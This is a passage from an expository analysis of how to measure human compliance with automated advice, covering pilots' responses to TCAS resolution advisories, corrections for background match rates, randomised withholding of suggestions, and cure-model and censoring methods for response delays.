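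A good response can end an advisory, because TCAS may weaken its advice after 10 seconds if the aircraft are already far enough apart. That would remove good responses from the later columns. The counts for climb advisories show no sign of this between 8 and 12 seconds. In that period, about the same share of advisories ended whether the second method classed the pilot as following (16 of 44) or not responding at all (13 of 35).

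Unlike a response window, Method A uses only the vertical speed at the chosen moment. A pilot who levels off by 12 seconds and is descending by 16 is therefore counted as "followed" at 12 seconds and "excessive" at 16. If we combine these two categories to count everyone who went at least as far as the advisory required, the rates are 42%, 66% and 78%. This combined rate keeps rising after 12 seconds, although the changing sample affects it too.

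In the table, 34% of responses were in the opposite direction, which Michalski and Drozdowski describe as the most critical for safety. Nearly all of them (315 of 348) were responses to level-off advisories. When a climbing aircraft receives a TCAS advisory to level off, Method A counts the response as opposite if the aircraft is still climbing at more than 500 feet per minute, however much it has reduced its climb rate. Drozdowski and Michalski wrote in their magazine article that these pilots had increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it, but the scoring rule does not test for that.

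In the level-off cases the researchers examined, the average vertical speed at the time of the advisory was above 2,100 feet per minute. If a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute waits the permitted 5 seconds and then slows at 0.25g, the aircraft is still climbing at about 652 feet per minute 8 seconds after the advisory. Method A therefore scores a textbook response as opposite. The same problem affects climb and descend advisories. If an aircraft is moving the wrong way at more than about 250 feet per minute, a textbook response is still too weak, or even opposite, at 8 seconds.

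### Method B: what the aircraft could have done by then

After the first edition came out in October 2020, EUROCONTROL received several comments, and the researchers added a second method. Method B asks whether the aircraft has changed its vertical speed as much as a standard pilot could have by that moment. For a first advisory that calls for a descent, or for an end to a climb, the calculation is

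A = V₀ − 482.61 × max(0, t − 5)

T = max(A, R) + 300

where V₀ is the vertical speed when the advisory appears, t is the number of seconds since then, and R is the speed the advisory requires. Climbs are positive and descents negative, so R is −1,500 for a descend advisory and 0 for a level-off. A is the speed that a standard pilot would have reached after 5 seconds of reaction time and an acceleration of 0.25g. T, the target, is the easier of A and R, with 300 feet per minute added for errors in the data. The pilot is following the advisory if the aircraft's vertical speed is below T, unless it is so far below as to be excessive. For advisories in the upward direction, the signs are reversed.

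For example, an aircraft might be climbing at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells the crew to descend. Eight seconds later, the pilot has had 3 seconds to accelerate, so A is 1,000 − 3 × 482.61, or about −448 feet per minute. Adding 300 gives a target of about −148 feet per minute. If the aircraft is descending at 400 feet per minute by then, the pilot is following the advisory under Method B, but the response is too weak under Method A, which requires a descent of more than 1,200 feet per minute.

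By 12 seconds, the allowance no longer applies. A is about −2,378, which is beyond what the advisory requires, so the target becomes −1,200. A pilot still descending at 400 feet per minute now has a "weak response", meaning that the vertical speed has changed by more than 300 feet per minute in the right direction but has not reached the target. A change of more than 300 feet per minute in the wrong direction is "opposite", and a change of 300 or less in either direction is "no response".

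Under Method B, pilots followed 561 of 1,029 advisories at 8 seconds (55%), compared with 391 of 1,032 under Method A (38%). Both methods scored the same events, except for the three instructions to maintain vertical speed, which only Method A scored. Opposite responses fell from 348 (34%) under Method A to 10 (1%) under Method B. Under Method B, another 318 responses (31%) were weak, and 94 pilots (9%) did not respond.

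The figure of 561 comes from adding up the report's breakdown by the aircraft's initial motion. Michalski and Drozdowski also give an overall Method B figure of 492 out of 894, which happens to be 55% as well. But the level-off counts in that total match the number of advisories that lasted 16 seconds or more, so the total seems to leave out 135 shorter ones.

Method B gives 55% at 8 seconds, and Method A gives the same figure at 12 seconds, when its failure to allow for acceleration no longer matters much. By then, a standard pilot has had 7 seconds to accelerate, which is enough to meet the full requirement from almost any starting speed. Under both methods, 19 of 91 pilots followed climb advisories and 27 of 88 followed descend advisories at 12 seconds. The choice of method therefore matters a great deal at 8 seconds but very little at 12.

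Method B also has weaknesses. Its margin of 300 feet per minute equals only about 0.6 seconds of acceleration at 0.25g, far less than the possible error in the start time. If the advisory began 3 seconds earlier than the radar showed, the pilot had 8 seconds to react instead of 5, and the method counts a slow response as following. A pilot who does nothing also counts as following, under either method, if the aircraft is already climbing at 1,300 feet per minute when TCAS issues a climb advisory.

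### Late responses and missing ones

The overall rates hide a large difference between types of advisory. The table compares the two methods at 8 seconds.

| First advisory | Number | Followed (A) | Opposite (A) | Following (B) | Weak (B) | No response (B) | Opposite (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% |
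| Level off, to stop a descent | 353 | 42% | 41% | 65% | 24% | 5% | under 1% |
| Level off, to stop a climb | 406 | 44% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 3% | 0% |

Under both methods, pilots followed level-off advisories about twice as often as climb or descend advisories. Allowing more time substantially raised the rate only for level-offs. Under Method A, going from 8 to 12 seconds raised the rate from 42% to 68% for level-offs that stopped a descent, and from 44% to 58% for those that stopped a climb. At 8, 12 and 16 seconds, the rates were 22%, 21% and 14% for climb advisories, and 25%, 31% and 23% for descend advisories.

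Michalski and Drozdowski also tracked how individual responses changed between 8 and 12 seconds under Method B. Of the pilots who had not responded to a climb or descend advisory at 8 seconds, 41 still had the advisory in force at 12 seconds, and none of them was following it. Of these, 36 had still not responded, 4 had moved the wrong way, and 1 had begun a weak response. Of the 66 pilots who began weakly, only 6 had reached the target by 12 seconds.

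Weak responses to level-off advisories were much more likely to improve. Among the advisories that lasted 16 seconds, 177 pilots were responding weakly at 8 seconds, and 78 of them were following four seconds later. The researchers suggest that pilots put off levelling until they reach a standard altitude, which many in aviation already suspect. In one case they plotted, the crew complied more than 20 seconds after the advisory and passed the other aircraft with 952 feet to spare.

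The error from a short latency threshold therefore depends on the type of advisory. With level-offs, many late responses are counted as refusals. With climbs and descents, a longer threshold captures very few additional responses, because most pilots who have not responded within 8 seconds still have not responded by 12. The study did not examine why they failed to respond.

If the first advisory is not enough, TCAS issues another, and the standard then allows only 2.5 seconds to react. The researchers scored 169 second advisories using Method A and found that pilots had followed 48% of them at 8 seconds. That is higher than the earlier figure of 38%, but most second advisories only told pilots to ease off because the danger had lessened. Another 29 called for a climb or descent, in some cases a stronger one or a reversal of the first advisory. Pilots followed 9 of these and responded too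 weakly or in the opposite direction to 18.

### Comparing groups of pilots

Michalski and Drozdowski conclude that pilots comply better with climb and descend advisories when the aircraft is already moving in the required direction, but the figures support this only for climbs. Under Method B at 8 seconds, 40% of pilots who were already climbing followed a climb advisory (29 of 73), compared with 25% of those who were descending (13 of 53). For descend advisories, 37% of pilots who were already descending complied (29 of 78), compared with 43% of those who were climbing (12 of 28), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

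A clearer pattern is that pilots in level flight rarely followed an instruction to climb or descend. Only 2 of 38 did, and 24 did not respond. These crews had to leave an altitude they were holding, whereas a crew told to level off only had to stop a climb or descent that would have ended soon anyway. The numbers are small, but this difference may help explain why pilots follow level-off advisories more often.

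The results for climb advisories do not support the common belief that pilots ignore advisories at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft. Under Method A at 8 seconds, pilots followed 3 of 11 climb advisories below 3,000 feet and 4 of 28 above 29,000 feet, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft. However, in 6 of the 11 low-altitude cases the aircraft was still descending, which Method A counts as an opposite response.

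Airline pilots did best under both methods, as the table of results at 8 seconds shows.

| Operator | Number | Followed (A) | Following (B) | Following or weak (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 763 | 41% | 59% | 88% |
| Cargo | 35 | 34% | 51% | 89% |
| Military and other | 46 | 33% | 41% | 61% |
| Business aircraft | 185 | 26% | 40% | 78% |

The gap between airlines and business aircraft is large under either method and is based on a fair number of cases. The rest of the ranking depends on what counts as following the advice. Cargo crews rank below airline crews if weak responses are excluded, but level with them if weak responses count. Business pilots rank last by the strict measures but well above military pilots by the loose one, because business pilots often responded weakly, while military pilots often did not respond at all.

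The ranking by country of registration also changes with the definition. Aircraft registered in member states of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency do slightly better than others under Method A (39% against 33%) and Method B (55% against 52%), but slightly worse when weak responses are included (85% against 88%). The researchers consider these differences too small to matter, and the reversal supports that judgement.

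The choice of method can also exaggerate a difference between aircraft types. Embraer regional jets had the best record of any type, with 62% following under Method A, compared with 36% for the much more numerous Airbus A320 family. Under Method B, which allows for reaction time and the aircraft's starting speed, the figures are 72% and 61%, so the gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 11.

### How close the aircraft came

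A following rate matters for safety only if following keeps aircraft apart. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at the vertical distance between the two aircraft when they were closest. They included only encounters with a single advisory in which the aircraft came within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally, and excluded excessive responses. The table gives the average distance under Method B, with the number of cases in parentheses.

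| Response at 8 s | Climb advisory | Descend advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Following | 625 ft (2) | 393 ft (5) |
| Weak | no cases | 336 ft (3) |
| No response | 297 ft (17) | 250 ft (9) |
| Opposite | 129 ft (1) | 69 ft (1) |

The averages fall in the expected order, and Method A produces the same order. But two of the figures are based on one case each, and individual results vary widely. Among the 17 pilots who did not respond to a climb advisory, the closest pass was 24 feet and the widest was 875 feet. The sample may also understate the benefit of following advisories, because it excludes encounters in which the response moved the aircraft more than 1,000 feet apart.

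Level-off advisories show no such order. When TCAS told climbing aircraft to level off, the responses that Method A classed as "opposite" ended with an average of 872 feet between the aircraft (7 cases), while those it classed as followed ended with 615 feet (6 cases). This doesn't show that disobeying is safer. According to the researchers, most of these "opposite" responses were late, and the aircraft often came closest long after the advisory, when the pilot had already levelled off. In those cases, the distance is a poor measure of the response at 8 seconds.

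Michalski and Drozdowski say these distances confirm the safety benefit of complying, but they also say there were too few cases for statistically significant conclusions, so the benefit is better treated as unconfirmed. They add that a proper safety assessment would need an estimate of how close the aircraft would have come without TCAS, which the study did not include.

### What became of the two methods

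The Method A figures spread first. IFALPA and IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international federations of pilots and air traffic controllers, repeated that pilots had followed only 38% of advisories correctly and had manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%. Neither figure means much without the scoring rule, and the second is badly misleading, since only 1% of pilots changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction by more than the margin of error. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a page on an aviation safety reference site, lists the 34% and the 1% side by side but describes the two methods' conclusions as similar. Both methods did find that many pilots do not comply fully, but their results for opposite responses are very different.

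Practice has since moved towards Method B. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025), an online calculator for investigators, uses only Method B, which SKYbrary calls "more sophisticated and nuanced". Users can choose when to score a response, but SKYbrary advises starting at 6 seconds, since the standard pilot has only just begun to act by then. The newest edition of the EUROCONTROL study listed on the page is from February 2022.

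IATA, the airlines' association, recommends that airlines use Method B to monitor their own crews, and it planned to add the results to its shared database in 2025. IATA lists the removal of radar delay errors as one of the method's improvements, but the formula does not correct for them. Recordings made on the aircraft could largely avoid these errors, because they can show both the advisory and the response without the radar's delay. Michalski and Drozdowski thought that such data might be needed to decide which method is better for judging pilots, but researchers generally could not get it for commercial, legal and practical reasons.

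## How many matching actions would have happened anyway?

Even a perfect cockpit recording would not show what the pilots would have done without the advisory. A raw following rate counts every matching action as a response to the advice, even when a good driver would have braked for a stopped car anyway or a DroneWorld click came before the alert. To correct for this, an analyst needs the background match rate, which is how often people take the matching action within the same response window when no suggestion is shown.

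A wider response window raises the background match rate. Suppose a drone operator shifts left for reasons of their own once every 20 seconds on average, at random moments. The chance of at least one such move within T seconds is 1 − e^(−T/20), which is about 10% for a 2-second window, 18% for 4 seconds and 33% for 8 seconds. With a 4-second window, an operator who had switched the voice off would still appear to follow 18% of the suggestions to shift left.

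### Correcting the following rate

Let M be the match rate with suggestions shown and B the match rate without them. Let F, the corrected following rate, be the chance that a suggestion prompts a matching action. Assume that this chance is independent of whether the person would have acted anyway. A case then ends without a match only if the person would not have acted alone and the suggestion also fails to prompt them:

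1 − M = (1 − B)(1 − F)

Solving for F gives

F = (M − B) / (1 − B)

With a 4-second threshold, 65 of 100 suggestions might end in a match (M = 0.65), including 18 that would have matched anyway (B = 0.18). The suggestions made a difference in the other 47, out of the 82 cases in which they could have, so F is 0.47 / 0.82, or about 0.57. F is negative if people take the suggested action less often with the advice than without it.

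The independence assumption easily fails, because an alert operator responds to the same events that trigger good advice. The 18% figure describes moves at random moments, but an assistant says "shift left" when there is an obstacle on the right, which the operator may also have seen. If the operator would have moved left at half of those moments anyway, B is 0.5 and F falls to 0.15 / 0.5, or 0.30. An analyst who measures B from ordinary stretches of the log will overstate the influence of the advice, possibly by a lot. The analyst has to measure B at moments when the system would have spoken, and there are four main ways to do this.

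### Comparing with people who get no advice

An experimenter can randomly assign some people to work without suggestions and count how often they take the matching action in the same situations. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an online game about running a virtual kitchen. Players assigned chopping, cooking and plating to virtual workers and tried to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible. After two rounds the chef left, and players had only a sous-chef and a server for the next four rounds.

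In those later rounds, one group saw a tip from a machine-learning algorithm, "server should cook twice", which is part of the best strategy. Another group saw the tip that earlier players had most often recommended, "server should cook once", which is wrong. A control group saw no tip. The researchers counted players as complying if their actions were consistent with the tip.

Players complied with the human tip more often than with the algorithm's, but this doesn't show that they preferred human advice, because the control group also took the action the human tip recommended at a high rate without seeing it. An earlier version of the paper, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, describes the two groups' rates as similar. M and B were therefore close, and the corrected following rate for the human tip was close to zero. Players who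 didn't see the algorithm's tip rarely had the server cook twice, as it recommended, while compliance among those who saw it more than doubled over the four rounds. After correction, the algorithm's tip therefore had the higher following rate, reversing the order of the raw rates.

Players of the game never have to act within seconds, because time in the kitchen advances only when they click a button. The logic of the comparison also applies to fast tasks, but the rates may not.

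A control group gives the right B only if it resembles the group with advice, and even randomly assigned groups can come to differ if people drop out. According to Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri's *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, 1,965 people attempted this version of the game in the main experiment, but only 1,011 completed it and met the inclusion criteria, which included finishing the rounds within a step limit. A helpful tip could keep weaker players in the sample who would otherwise have failed, making the groups less alike.

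People who had the advice but did not use it cannot serve as a control group. *A Staff-Directed Electronic Medical Record Alert to Increase Chlamydia Screening* describes an alert that let clinic staff open a ready-made order form for the test. In obstetrics and gynaecology offices, clinicians ordered the test in 89% of visits when staff opened the form and in 32.1% when they did not. Clinicians therefore often ordered the test without the form, but 32.1% is not the background match rate, because staff presumably opened the form mostly when the patient had already agreed to a test.

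### Logging suggestions without showing them

A system can also compute and log its suggestions without giving them to anyone. The analyst then counts the matching actions that occurred after each time a suggestion would have been given.

*Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) Light Vehicle Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation* (Nodine, Lam and colleagues, 2011) used this method on public roads. In Michigan, 108 drivers each drove a car with a prototype, rule-based crash-warning system. For the first 12 days the car logged its warnings silently, and for the next 28 days the driver received them. The researchers checked whether drivers braked or steered within 5 seconds of warnings about real hazards. For most types of warning, drivers responded only slightly more often when they received the warning than when it was silent, so most of the responses would have happened anyway.

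Drivers who braked still did so sooner and harder when the forward-collision warning was audible. On average, they braked 0.58 seconds after an audible warning and 1.03 seconds after a silent one, with peak decelerations of 2.02 and 1.50 metres per second squared. A warning can therefore be useful even if the corrected following rate is close to zero, because it may lead drivers who would have braked anyway to brake sooner. A shorter latency threshold would pick up more of this effect. Some of the drivers who received audible warnings had probably begun to react before they heard anything, because their average of 0.58 seconds is below the 0.7 seconds that Green gives for an alert driver who expects to brake.

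Silent logging gives a fair baseline only if the silent and active periods contain the same kinds of cases. This seems reasonable for forward-collision warnings, whose frequency barely changed (0.43 per 100 miles in the silent period and 0.41 afterwards). But lane-drift warnings fell from 11.20 to 5.77 per 100 miles because drivers kept their lanes better and signalled more often, and the share caused by deliberate lane crossings fell from 51% to 38%. A driver changing lanes on purpose has no reason to steer back, so a larger share of cases in the silent period were unlikely to lead to a correction. Subtracting that period's match rate would therefore overstate the influence of lane-drift warnings.

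One medical study measured both M and B. In *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior in an Outpatient Setting*, Steele, Eisert and colleagues (2005) studied rule-based alerts about drugs and laboratory tests in a primary-care clinic. The rules ran unseen for 17 weeks before doctors began to receive the alerts, according to *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, a summary of the study. Doctors ordered the relevant test 39% of the time in the silent period (B) and 51% of the time afterwards (M). The corrected rate is (0.51 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 20%, which means the alerts changed what doctors did in about one in five of the cases where they would not have ordered the test anyway.

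Even the 20% depends on nothing else having changed between the two periods. People may learn to take the advised action on their own, which can look like following advice. In the easier version of the kitchen game, where the chef stayed, more and more players stopped assigning the server any cooking, although none of them had seen a tip to do so. Bastani and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. A before-and-after comparison would have credited that improvement to whatever advice was introduced in between. The researchers avoided this problem by running all their groups at the same time.

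### Withholding suggestions at random

A researcher can also randomise each suggestion instead of dividing people or periods. In a *micro-randomised trial*, each time the system could send a prompt, it decides at random whether to do so. Researchers developed the method for phone health apps, which might suggest a walk. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) notes that a single participant may be randomised hundreds or thousands of times. The moments with a prompt give M and the moments without one give B, for the same people in the same weeks. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) extends the method to several kinds of prompt with a yes-or-no result, such as whether a matching action followed.

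Because the random choices continue throughout the study, researchers can also see whether the influence fades. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) reports that suggestions to be physically active had an average effect of 0.131 on the trial's outcome scale (95% interval −0.006 to 0.268), so the effect could have been zero. When the analysts let the effect change steadily over the study, the estimate for the start was 0.507 (interval 0.201 to 0.814). The suggestions seem to have worked at first and then become much less effective.

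The number of withheld suggestions limits how precisely an analyst can estimate B. If the true B is 0.18 and the system withholds 50 suggestions, the estimate will usually fall between about 0.07 and 0.29. With M at 0.65, the corrected rate could then range from 0.51 to 0.62. That is precise enough for many purposes, so a modest number of withheld suggestions is probably worth having.

Random withholding works only if a person who hears nothing behaves like a person with no assistant. This is a bigger problem in a cockpit than on a phone. An operator who is used to hearing about every obstacle may take silence to mean that the way is clear, and so act less often when advice is withheld than someone working alone would. That would make the estimate of B too low and the corrected rate too high.

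Withholding advice can also be dangerous for the same reason. A phone user who misses one suggestion to take a walk loses very little, and may even benefit. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), a review of the method, warns that too many notifications irritate people and make the prompts less effective. But a researcher who withheld a resolution advisory from an airliner would risk the lives of everyone on board. Withholding is unethical when the suggestion is known to prevent serious harm and the person has no equally good way to notice the danger. It is worse when people rely on the system and do not know that it may withhold advice.

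A silent period before a new system goes live is easier to defend, because it removes no existing protection. The Michigan drivers had no working crash warnings for 12 days, but they were no worse off than in an ordinary car. This argument also weakens once evidence shows that the warnings prevent crashes. For established systems like TCAS, a simulator is usually the only acceptable place to withhold advice, and pilots in a simulator may expect trouble.

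### Predicting what the person would have done

When nobody can withhold anything, an analyst can build a model of unaided behaviour from logs made without the assistant. The model estimates π(a | s), the probability that a person takes action a in situation s. If the system made n suggestions, the background match rate is roughly the average of the model's predictions for them:

B ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

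Here aᵢ is the action the i-th suggestion called for, and sᵢ is the situation at the time. For a control task, π must be the probability that the action occurs within the response window.

Bastani and colleagues used a related approach to choose their algorithm's tip, though not to correct a following rate. They recorded how people played without the algorithm's tip and estimated how much each candidate tip would improve those games. They had to assume that a tip would not much change the situations players faced. In the 2021 version, they write that they did not observe a substantial shift. In the published version, however, they explain that a rival tip failed because players who apply a tip move into situations they have not met before and must learn to handle.

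This is a serious problem for control tasks, where each move changes what comes next. A drone that has followed three suggestions may be somewhere that no unaided operator would have flown it, so the model has no data for that situation. The log must also contain everything that guided the operator. If the operator saw an obstacle that the sensors did not record, the model will predict no move, and the analyst will credit the assistant with a move that the operator made alone. This method relies more on assumptions than the other three, so it is best to test the model first on unaided logs that were not used to build it.

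### Correcting one case at a time

Even when B comes from the right moments, a single correction for the whole log can hide differences between cases. Suppose 50 of 100 suggestions concern visible obstacles and the other 50 concern hidden ones.

| Obstacle | M | B | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Hidden | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

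The plain average of 0.84 and 0.40 is 0.62. The pooled rate is lower, at 0.57, because hidden obstacles account for 50 of the 82 cases in which the operator would not have moved without advice. Independence fails here because the operator is more likely to follow advice in the cases where it is least needed. The pooled rate is correct for the 82 cases, but it doesn't describe all 100.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) corrected each case separately. It reanalysed ten sets of decisions that people made with help from machine-learning systems, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a hotel review was fake. The aim was to compare AI advice with an alternative in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. These were classification tasks, not fast control, but they show how high a background match rate can be. When the first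 person disagreed with a correct AI, the second person gave the same answer as the AI in 71% of cases without having seen it.

In six of the datasets, people answered each question before they saw the advice. In the other four, separate groups answered with and without the AI, so the researchers had to infer acceptance. They applied the correction formula to each case. They took the difference in how often the two groups agreed with the AI, M − B, and divided it by the share of the no-AI group that disagreed with the AI, 1 − B, which is the most that advice could raise agreement. They then averaged the results within each dataset, separately for correct and incorrect advice.

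Their rule has exceptions. If the no-AI group agreed with the AI unanimously, there is no room for change, and the rule sets acceptance to zero. It does the same when the result is negative or above 1. (A result above 1 should never occur, because M cannot exceed 1.)

Scoring acceptance as zero in unanimous cases lowers the estimate, because it counts them as refusals even though nobody could have shown any influence. If a fifth of the cases are unanimous and acceptance in the rest is 40%, the average drops to 32%. It would be better to leave unanimous cases out.

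Setting negative values to zero raises the estimate. A negative value may mean that the advice made people less likely to agree with it, but in a small group it is often due to chance. Removing these values leaves the chance increases in agreement with nothing to offset them. In the hotel-review data, only five people judged each review without advice, and their accuracy was barely better than chance. If five people with advice and five without each had an even chance of agreeing with the AI, and the advice had no effect, the estimated average acceptance would still be about 19%. The distortion should be much smaller in the two other sets of reviews and the set of news headlines, where each case had about 90 or more judgements without advice.

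Across all ten datasets, Berger and colleagues report that people adopted correct advice that opposed their own judgement in 34% of cases and rejected incorrect advice in 80%. The two distortions have opposite effects and occur in only four of the datasets, so they may not have changed these figures much. An analyst with a small log can avoid most of the distortion by summing M − B over all cases, including negative values, and dividing the result by the sum of 1 − B. Chance gains and losses then largely cancel, but the pooled rate gives more weight to the cases people would have missed on their own.

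## Can the following rate be estimated when reaction times are unknown?

When reaction times are unknown, an analyst can calculate the corrected following rate at many latency thresholds and plot the results as a curve, rather than choose a single threshold. If the curve rises and then levels off, the level where it flattens estimates the share of suggestions that people ever follow, and the rise shows how long they take to follow them.

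The formula extends the correction at one time point. Let p be the chance that a suggestion ever prompts a matching action, F(t) the share of those prompted actions that come within t seconds, and B(t) the background match rate within t seconds. The match rate is then

M(t) = 1 − [1 − pF(t)][1 − B(t)]

This assumes, as before, that the suggestion's influence is independent of whether the person would have acted anyway. An analyst can measure M(t) and B(t), and rearranging the formula gives

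pF(t) = [M(t) − B(t)] / [1 − B(t)]

In the earlier example, a drone operator shifts left unprompted once every 20 seconds on average, and 65 of 100 suggestions end in a match within 4 seconds. Suppose the same log contains 45 matches within 2 seconds and 75 within 8.

| Threshold | Match rate M | Background B | Corrected rate pF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 4 s | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
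| 8 s | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Between 4 and 8 seconds, the match rate rises by 10 percentage points but the corrected rate rises by only 5, so the corrected curve is nearly level. A lognormal distribution of delays, a skewed shape described below, fits all three points if p is 0.63 and half of the prompted moves come within 1.6 seconds. A Weibull distribution also gives p = 0.63. On either fit, about 37% of the suggestions would go unfollowed however long the analyst waited. Three points are too few to test a curve with three adjustable numbers, so a real analysis should use every recorded delay.

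Background matches limit how long it is worth waiting for a response. With 100 suggestions and B known exactly, the margin of error on the corrected rate is about 11 percentage points at 2 seconds and 13 at 8 seconds. It rises to 24 points at 30 seconds, because by then 78% of cases would match without any suggestion.

### Cases that never respond

Statisticians call this kind of model a *mixture cure model* because they developed it for diseases that kill some patients and leave others cured. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1949 paper by Boag, who found that the survival times of patients who died of cancer roughly followed a lognormal distribution. He reasoned that a sample of patients treated early would also include many who were still alive and symptom-free ten years later. He therefore proposed that treatment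 permanently cured some patients and that the rest would die of cancer unless something else killed them first.

Boag fitted the model to data from 121 women with breast cancer. Their curve of deaths levels off at about 70%, which puts the cured share at 30%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 48%. The curve is almost flat after 90 months, but one woman died at about 121 months, so even a long level stretch doesn't prove that there will be no more deaths.

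To apply the model to advice, we replace death with following a suggestion. The word "cured" then fits badly, since it describes a suggestion that nobody would ever follow, but the mathematics is the same. When medical researchers don't know what patients died of, they can multiply the cure model by the survival expected of similar people in the general population, which corresponds to 1 − B(t) here.

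The model estimates proportions but doesn't classify individual cases. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that nobody directly observes whether a given patient is cured. In a control log, p also describes suggestions more than people, so a value of 0.63 could mean that every operator follows 63% of the advice, or that 63% of operators follow all of it and the rest follow none.

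### Stopping the clock too early

If the drone log had kept only the first 4 seconds after each suggestion, the corrected rates of 0.39 and 0.57 would fit two different accounts equally well. Operators might eventually follow 63% of suggestions, and do so quickly, or they might eventually follow all of them, but often slowly. Both accounts assume that delays are lognormally distributed.

| | Follow 63%, quickly | Follow all, slowly |
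|---|---|---|
| Corrected rate at 2 s | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Corrected rate at 4 s | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Corrected rate at 8 s | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Median delay | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Time by which 99% of prompted moves have come | 8 s | 96 s |

If an operator has not responded to a suggestion after 4 seconds, the chance that they will still follow it is 14% in the first account and 100% in the second. No analysis of the first 4 seconds can show which account is right. By 8 seconds the accounts differ by 11 percentage points, but with 100 suggestions that difference is still within the margin of error.

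Maller and colleagues call follow-up "sufficient" if observation lasts at least as long as the slowest possible response. When observation is shorter and the curve is still rising at the end, very different values of p fit almost equally well. An analyst who takes the last observed height as p counts slow followers as people who would never have followed. Fitting a model doesn't reliably remove this error. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at an earlier and a later date. The early estimates of average survival could be meaningfully wrong, and the direction of the error was unpredictable.

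Their tutorial recommends three checks before anyone uses a cure model. Experts judge whether it makes sense that some cases would never respond, the analyst looks for a level stretch at the end of the curve, and a numerical test follows. One such test, by Selukar and Othus, requires that a cure model fit better than an ordinary one, that the estimated share that never responds exceed 2.5%, and that a ratio r be below 0.05. This ratio is the share of eventual responders who have yet to respond, divided by the share of all cases still without a response. With the first account in the table, r is about 0.22 at 4 seconds and 0.03 at 8, so the log would meet the ratio condition only with the longer observation. The cut-offs come from work on medical survival data, and a control task may need others.

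*A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to calculate how much longer to observe. The method compares the share of cases without a response at the end of the study with the share that a fitted model predicts will never respond. If the observed share is clearly larger, responses are probably still to come. The analyst then picks a tolerance, such as 1% of eventual responders yet to respond, and reads the necessary time from the fitted curve. That time depends heavily on the fit, and from the 4-second log it could be 8 seconds or 96.

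### Suggestions that expire or change

In a control task, the assistant often withdraws or replaces a suggestion before anyone can see whether the operator would have followed it. Statisticians call such a case *censored* because observation ended before the outcome was known. If the assistant withdraws "shift left" after 2 seconds, the analyst knows only that the operator had not moved by then. Models of laboratory reaction times can also treat a trial with no response by the time limit as censored, as *The Mixed-Sparse-Smooth-Model Toolbox (MSSM)* (2025) describes.

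The standard method for censored cases is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which counts each case for as long as it lasted. Suppose an operator hears ten suggestions and follows four within 2 seconds. The assistant then withdraws two of the remaining six, and the operator follows one of the last four in the next 2 seconds. The chance that a suggestion goes unfollowed is 6 in 10 for the first 2 seconds and 3 in 4 for the next 2. Multiplying these gives a 45% chance that it is still unfollowed at 4 seconds, so the estimated following rate by then is 55%.

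Counting the two withdrawn suggestions as refusals would give 50%. Leaving them out would give 63%, which is too high because it removes only cases where the operator had been slow. Censoring a suggestion that a newer one has replaced is also better than dropping it, because the time before the replacement still contains information. The background correction can be applied afterwards, with the Kaplan–Meier estimate as M(t).

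The method assumes that the cases cut short would have gone on like the others, an assumption Wang and Zhou (2026) state in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They studied real-road recordings of drivers taking over from systems that control a car's speed and steering. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the one ahead when the system switched off. They estimated that half of these conflicts eased within about 2.1 seconds and three quarters within 5. In some recordings, tracking of the car ahead ended before the conflict eased, and Wang and Zhou note that this may have depended on the traffic.

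The assumption can easily fail for automated advice. TCAS may weaken an advisory because the pilot has responded well, and a drone assistant may withdraw "shift left" because the operator hesitated until the gap closed. In the drone case, slow operators account for most of the withdrawn suggestions, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate will be too high.

A *competing event* prevents the outcome rather than hiding it. Suppose that in two of the ten cases the operator moved to the right after 2 seconds, and the assistant had not withdrawn its advice. Those operators made a different choice, so the following rate at 4 seconds is 5 in 10. Treating these two cases as censored would give 55% again, but that is the rate in an imaginary situation where nobody moves right and those two operators behave like the rest.

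Cure models can include competing events, but "never" can then have more than one meaning. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that some models rule out only the event of interest and leave the other risks in place. An operator who moves right never follows that suggestion but still acts, while another may never move at all. A designer would want to separate these cases because the first operator may disagree with the advice and the second may not have heard it.

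Studies of hospital alarms often drop late responses instead. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* reports a secondary analysis that excluded response times above 20 seconds in two intensive-care units. In the adult unit, the average of the remaining times rose from 3.17 to 4.68 seconds after the programme. Nurses may have become slower, but the average would also have risen if some responses had sped up from 30 seconds to 15. Censoring at 20 seconds would have kept the slow cases in the analysis.

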